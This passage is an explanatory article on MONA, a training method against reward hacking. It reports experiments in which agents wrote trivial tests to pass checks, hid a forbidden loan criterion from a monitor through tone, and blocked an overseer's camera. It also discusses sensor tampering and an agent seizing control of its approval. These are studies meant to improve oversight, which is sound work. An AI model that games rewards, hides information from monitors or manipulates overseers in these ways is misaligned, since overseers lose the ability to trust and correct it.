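$$r(s,a)=A(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}A(s',a')\Big]$$

Adding the discounted value of the best next action to this reward cancels the second term and leaves A. The far-sighted agent therefore values each action at exactly the approval that action would get. So we can't tell what an agent will do just from knowing that its discount factor is zero. If an overseer approves of gathering money and avoiding shutdown because both help with the task, the myopic agent will do both. It no longer has an instrumental incentive to do so, but only because the overseer now rewards both directly.

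The equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence how the numbers are produced. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step for behaving as intended, and a faulty reward function gives 10 per step in a state that should get nothing. At γ = 0.99, a far-sighted agent would go without reward for up to 229 steps to reach that state. A myopic agent goes there only if the overseer approves of the steps needed to reach it. The myopic agent therefore no longer gains by steering towards states that the reward function overrates.

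How much protection this gives depends on the kind of error. If the state yields too much reward because a sensor fails there, the overseer has no reason to approve of steps towards it, even if they don't realize that the sensor failure is the reason for going there. But an overseer who sincerely overrates the state will approve of every step towards it, and the myopic agent will reach it just as surely as the far-sighted one.

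An overseer's own forecasts can also mislead them. To grade the first paragraph of a long report, an overseer might imagine how the agent will continue it. If the imagined continuation contains a persuasive but false argument, the overseer may reward the opening for leading to it. A vaguer forecast would leave out the argument, but it might also be useless for grading plans that depend on exact details, such as an engine design. Skeptics of myopic training expect any forecast good enough to produce a competitive agent to also expose the overseer to manipulation. Its defenders expect that overseers can more easily make forecasts that are useful for training without being manipulated by them, especially if the overseers are more capable than the agent.

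### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same feedback at each step and differed only in whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier action.

The first environment was the earlier test-writing task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test grades counted a tenth as much as the program's reward. Because the model already solved such problems well, the experimenters instructed it to act as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve. They acknowledge that this may have affected training in subtle ways.

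After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was writing trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it tested the same already sorted list ten times, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted its input. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward but did worse on high-quality tests that neither kind of agent had seen.

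In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. By construction, the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent earned 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if it ignored nationality. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

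MONA agents scored about 0.4 and ordinarily trained agents scored close to the maximum of 1, but the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1 for both. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, when a teacher applying for a loan was Welsh, which meant the loan should be accepted, the summary presented the teacher's finances favourably. When the experimenters changed only the nationality to English, the summary described the same finances as a cause for concern. Swapping the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores but did not change the MONA agents' scores.

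The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent would have received more reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still concealed it, probably because the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

In a further check, an untrained copy of the model made the decisions using the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the agent was mostly exploiting how any reader responds to a gloomy description. Later, the agent did considerably better than the copy. By then its two steps had adapted to each other, a kind of coordination that MONA gives no incentive to learn.

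Agents don't always learn such strategies under ordinary training. In an abandoned third experiment with language models, two agents competed in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns winning at low prices. They sometimes tried this, even encoding their spending limits in their opening bids, but settled into normal bidding under both ordinary training and MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suspect problems with the training set-up, so the result isn't evidence for or against MONA.

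### Varying the horizon

A language-model environment with only two steps can compare only horizons of one and two. For longer horizons, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, the grid world in which an agent can block a camera and push a second box into a hole. Each box adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The reward for the second box would offset the penalty for 100 steps, so an agent that maximizes reward over the whole episode does best by blocking the camera whenever it has time.

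They computed the approval as the future value of each action under a policy that pushes in only one box, then added random noise to imitate an unreliable overseer. They also let the agent plan over a chosen number of steps before the approval took over. A horizon of one step is MONA, and a horizon of 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning.

A longer horizon led to more blocking of the camera. As the approval became noisier, the agents with the shortest horizons failed more often to get any box into the hole, and good performance required a longer horizon. Even with heavy noise, some intermediate horizon gave strong performance without hacking. Agents that received no approval at all needed longer horizons to solve the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval.

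The safe range also depended on how hard the hack was. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, it could plan further ahead without hacking. The experimenters could find the range because they had built the hack themselves, but a designer who doesn't know what hacks exist has to guess it.

The contrast was just as clear when they trained neural networks instead of calculating the best actions exactly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the results that Farquhar and colleagues had released:

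| Outcome | Ordinary training | MONA with ideal approval |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |

In a separate run, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The agent unlearned the hack and adopted the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn it. MONA therefore keeps agents from discovering the hack and also stops rewarding it in agents that already know it.

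These experiments support the claim that the horizon itself matters, since both methods received the same feedback. They provide less evidence about whether overseers can supply good approval. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, and noise is a milder error than an overseer's systematic misunderstanding.

### Approval that depends on results

The obvious way to improve an overseer's forecasts is to show it what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, letting the copy decide, and using the reward for its decision as the approval for the summary. The agent's objective still covered only one step, but the agent learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen copy used that information in its decisions.

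Approval can depend on results to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct it, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can earn approval |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the action would help the overseer to finish the task | Only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Plans whose value the overseer can see |
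| Delegates the prediction, for example to a prediction market | Also hacks that the forecasters foresee but don't report |
| Finishes the task after the action and uses the result | Also hacks that the overseer might complete unwittingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Any hack, as in ordinary training |

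The third row shows how the burden of foresight is connected to the safety problem. In the loan environment, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would succeed. Better forecasts of reward make the agent more capable, but they improve safety only if the overseer also learns what the agent is being rewarded for.

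Farquhar and colleagues used the second method in their main language-model experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. This method lets the agent do more than the overseer could alone, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. The overseer can also take as long as necessary, commission research or ask the agent to explain itself.

Heath began to test replacing the ideal overseer with a learned model. In Camera Dropbox, one simple classifier estimated how likely each action was to be part of intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to be part of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run with calibrated classifiers, the agent did not hack, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

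This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that usually fails has few chances to hack. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn to block the camera.

### Why shorter is not provably safer

It cannot be proved in general that a longer horizon brings more reward and more hacking, although the Camera Dropbox results suggest this pattern. Farquhar and colleagues show why with a small example. An agent chooses once between an upper and a lower path, and each path then runs for three steps. The upper path has a total return of 91, and the lower has −91. An agent that counts one reward takes the upper path, but an agent that counts two takes the lower one.

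The following rewards have this effect:

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total of the first two | Total of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | 9 | −91 |

The one-step agent makes the right choice by luck, because the path with the largest first reward also has the largest total. The two-step agent chooses wrongly because it counts the second reward but not the third. Only an agent that counts all three rewards is guaranteed to do at least as well as the others.

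With these numbers, an agent that discounts geometrically chooses the upper path at every γ, so the reversal depends on a sharp cut-off. With other rewards, discounting can also produce reversals. If the second rewards are −30 and 30, the agent takes the upper path when γ is below about 0.04, the lower path up to about 0.26, and the upper path again above that.

Suppose that the 100 at the end of the upper path comes from tampering with a sensor. The most short-sighted agent ends up tampering with the sensor, while the agent that looks one step further avoids it. Proving that shorter horizons are safer would therefore require assumptions about the agent's possible environments, such as that the first step of a hack seldom has the highest immediate reward. Using an overseer's approval doesn't remove this problem, because each step of a disastrous plan might also look best to the overseer.

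The theorem about myopic training covers only the agent's incentives, so it doesn't rule out a MONA agent setting up a hack by accident. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than deliberate planning. They argue that in the real world, long plans whose outcomes look good but aren't are hard to find, and an agent that isn't searching for one is unlikely to hit on it. This is plausible for elaborate deception, but less reassuring for damage that requires no cleverness, such as using up a resource too quickly, where the action with the best immediate reward is often the harmful one.

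### What the overseer can't see

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, though Farquhar and colleagues expect these to produce useless behaviour more often than dangerous behaviour if each step is small. They concede that the step might have to be very small for a strongly superhuman agent, and the required size is unknown.

The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The standard example is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who graded moves as the program played them would have given it a low score, and a MONA agent would have learned not to play it. In Go, giving up such a move has no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a move that has a high predicted return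 but that the overseer doesn't understand could be a good new strategy or could exploit an error in the reward, and MONA discards it in either case.

Routine tasks should involve a smaller loss of capability. In a discussion of the method, a commenter worried that an agent trained to use a computer would learn actions that impress its judges but accomplish nothing. Farquhar and colleagues replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking the wrong link, but would then approve of going back and clicking the right one, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. They would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which prevents many simple mistakes without revealing how the whole task turns out.

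Because of these costs, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first, but warned against using the monitor's output as a training signal in ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, since training removes the hacks the monitor detects and leaves the ones it misses.

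Their last reservation is that an agent whose goals differ from its reward might reason about its own situation and use a single step to commit its later selves to a plan. Training by approval gives it no incentive to do this, but the kind of agent that succeeds in training might do it anyway.

### A perfect planner with a short objective

An AIXI with γ = 0 could work under approval without training. It would predict the number the overseer would enter after each possible action and choose the action with the highest expected number. The theorem about incentives applies to it more directly than to a trained agent, which might have a hidden long-term goal.

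The argument that accidents are unlikely also applies here in part, since this agent doesn't search for multi-step hacks. But the reassurance about single-step hacks doesn't apply, because it relies on the chance that a trained agent may never try the one message that would deceive its overseer. A perfect planner considers every message it can send, and if it expects one to earn more than an honest proposal, it sends that message.

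The short objective still raises the chance of success an agent needs before it will attempt manipulation. Suppose an honest proposal earns an approval of 0.8, an attempt to take control of the approval earns 1 if it works, and a failed attempt earns 0 for that step only. An agent with γ = 0 makes the attempt if it sees more than an 80% chance of success. If success would also earn 1 at every later step, an agent with γ = 0.99 needs only about a 4% chance. But both agents would make an attempt that was certain to work.

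The timing of the approval also matters more for a perfect planner. Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to spend a whole research project on one evaluation. If the action takes effect during that project, it has months to influence the number the researchers eventually enter, which is still the agent's next reward. The overseer should therefore grade a proposal before anyone carries it out, so that the proposal can influence the grade only through the people and machines that read it. BoMAI's sealed room limits the agent's influence in a similar way.

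Approval recovers less of a perfect planner's ability than of an ordinary agent's, because the perfect planner has more ability to lose. AIXI may be able to predict that a strange move wins the game, but with γ = 0 this knowledge affects its choice only if it changes what the overseer will approve. Letting the agent explain its proposals would show the overseer more of what the agent knows. It would also give the agent more opportunity to persuade the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make single-step hacking more likely.
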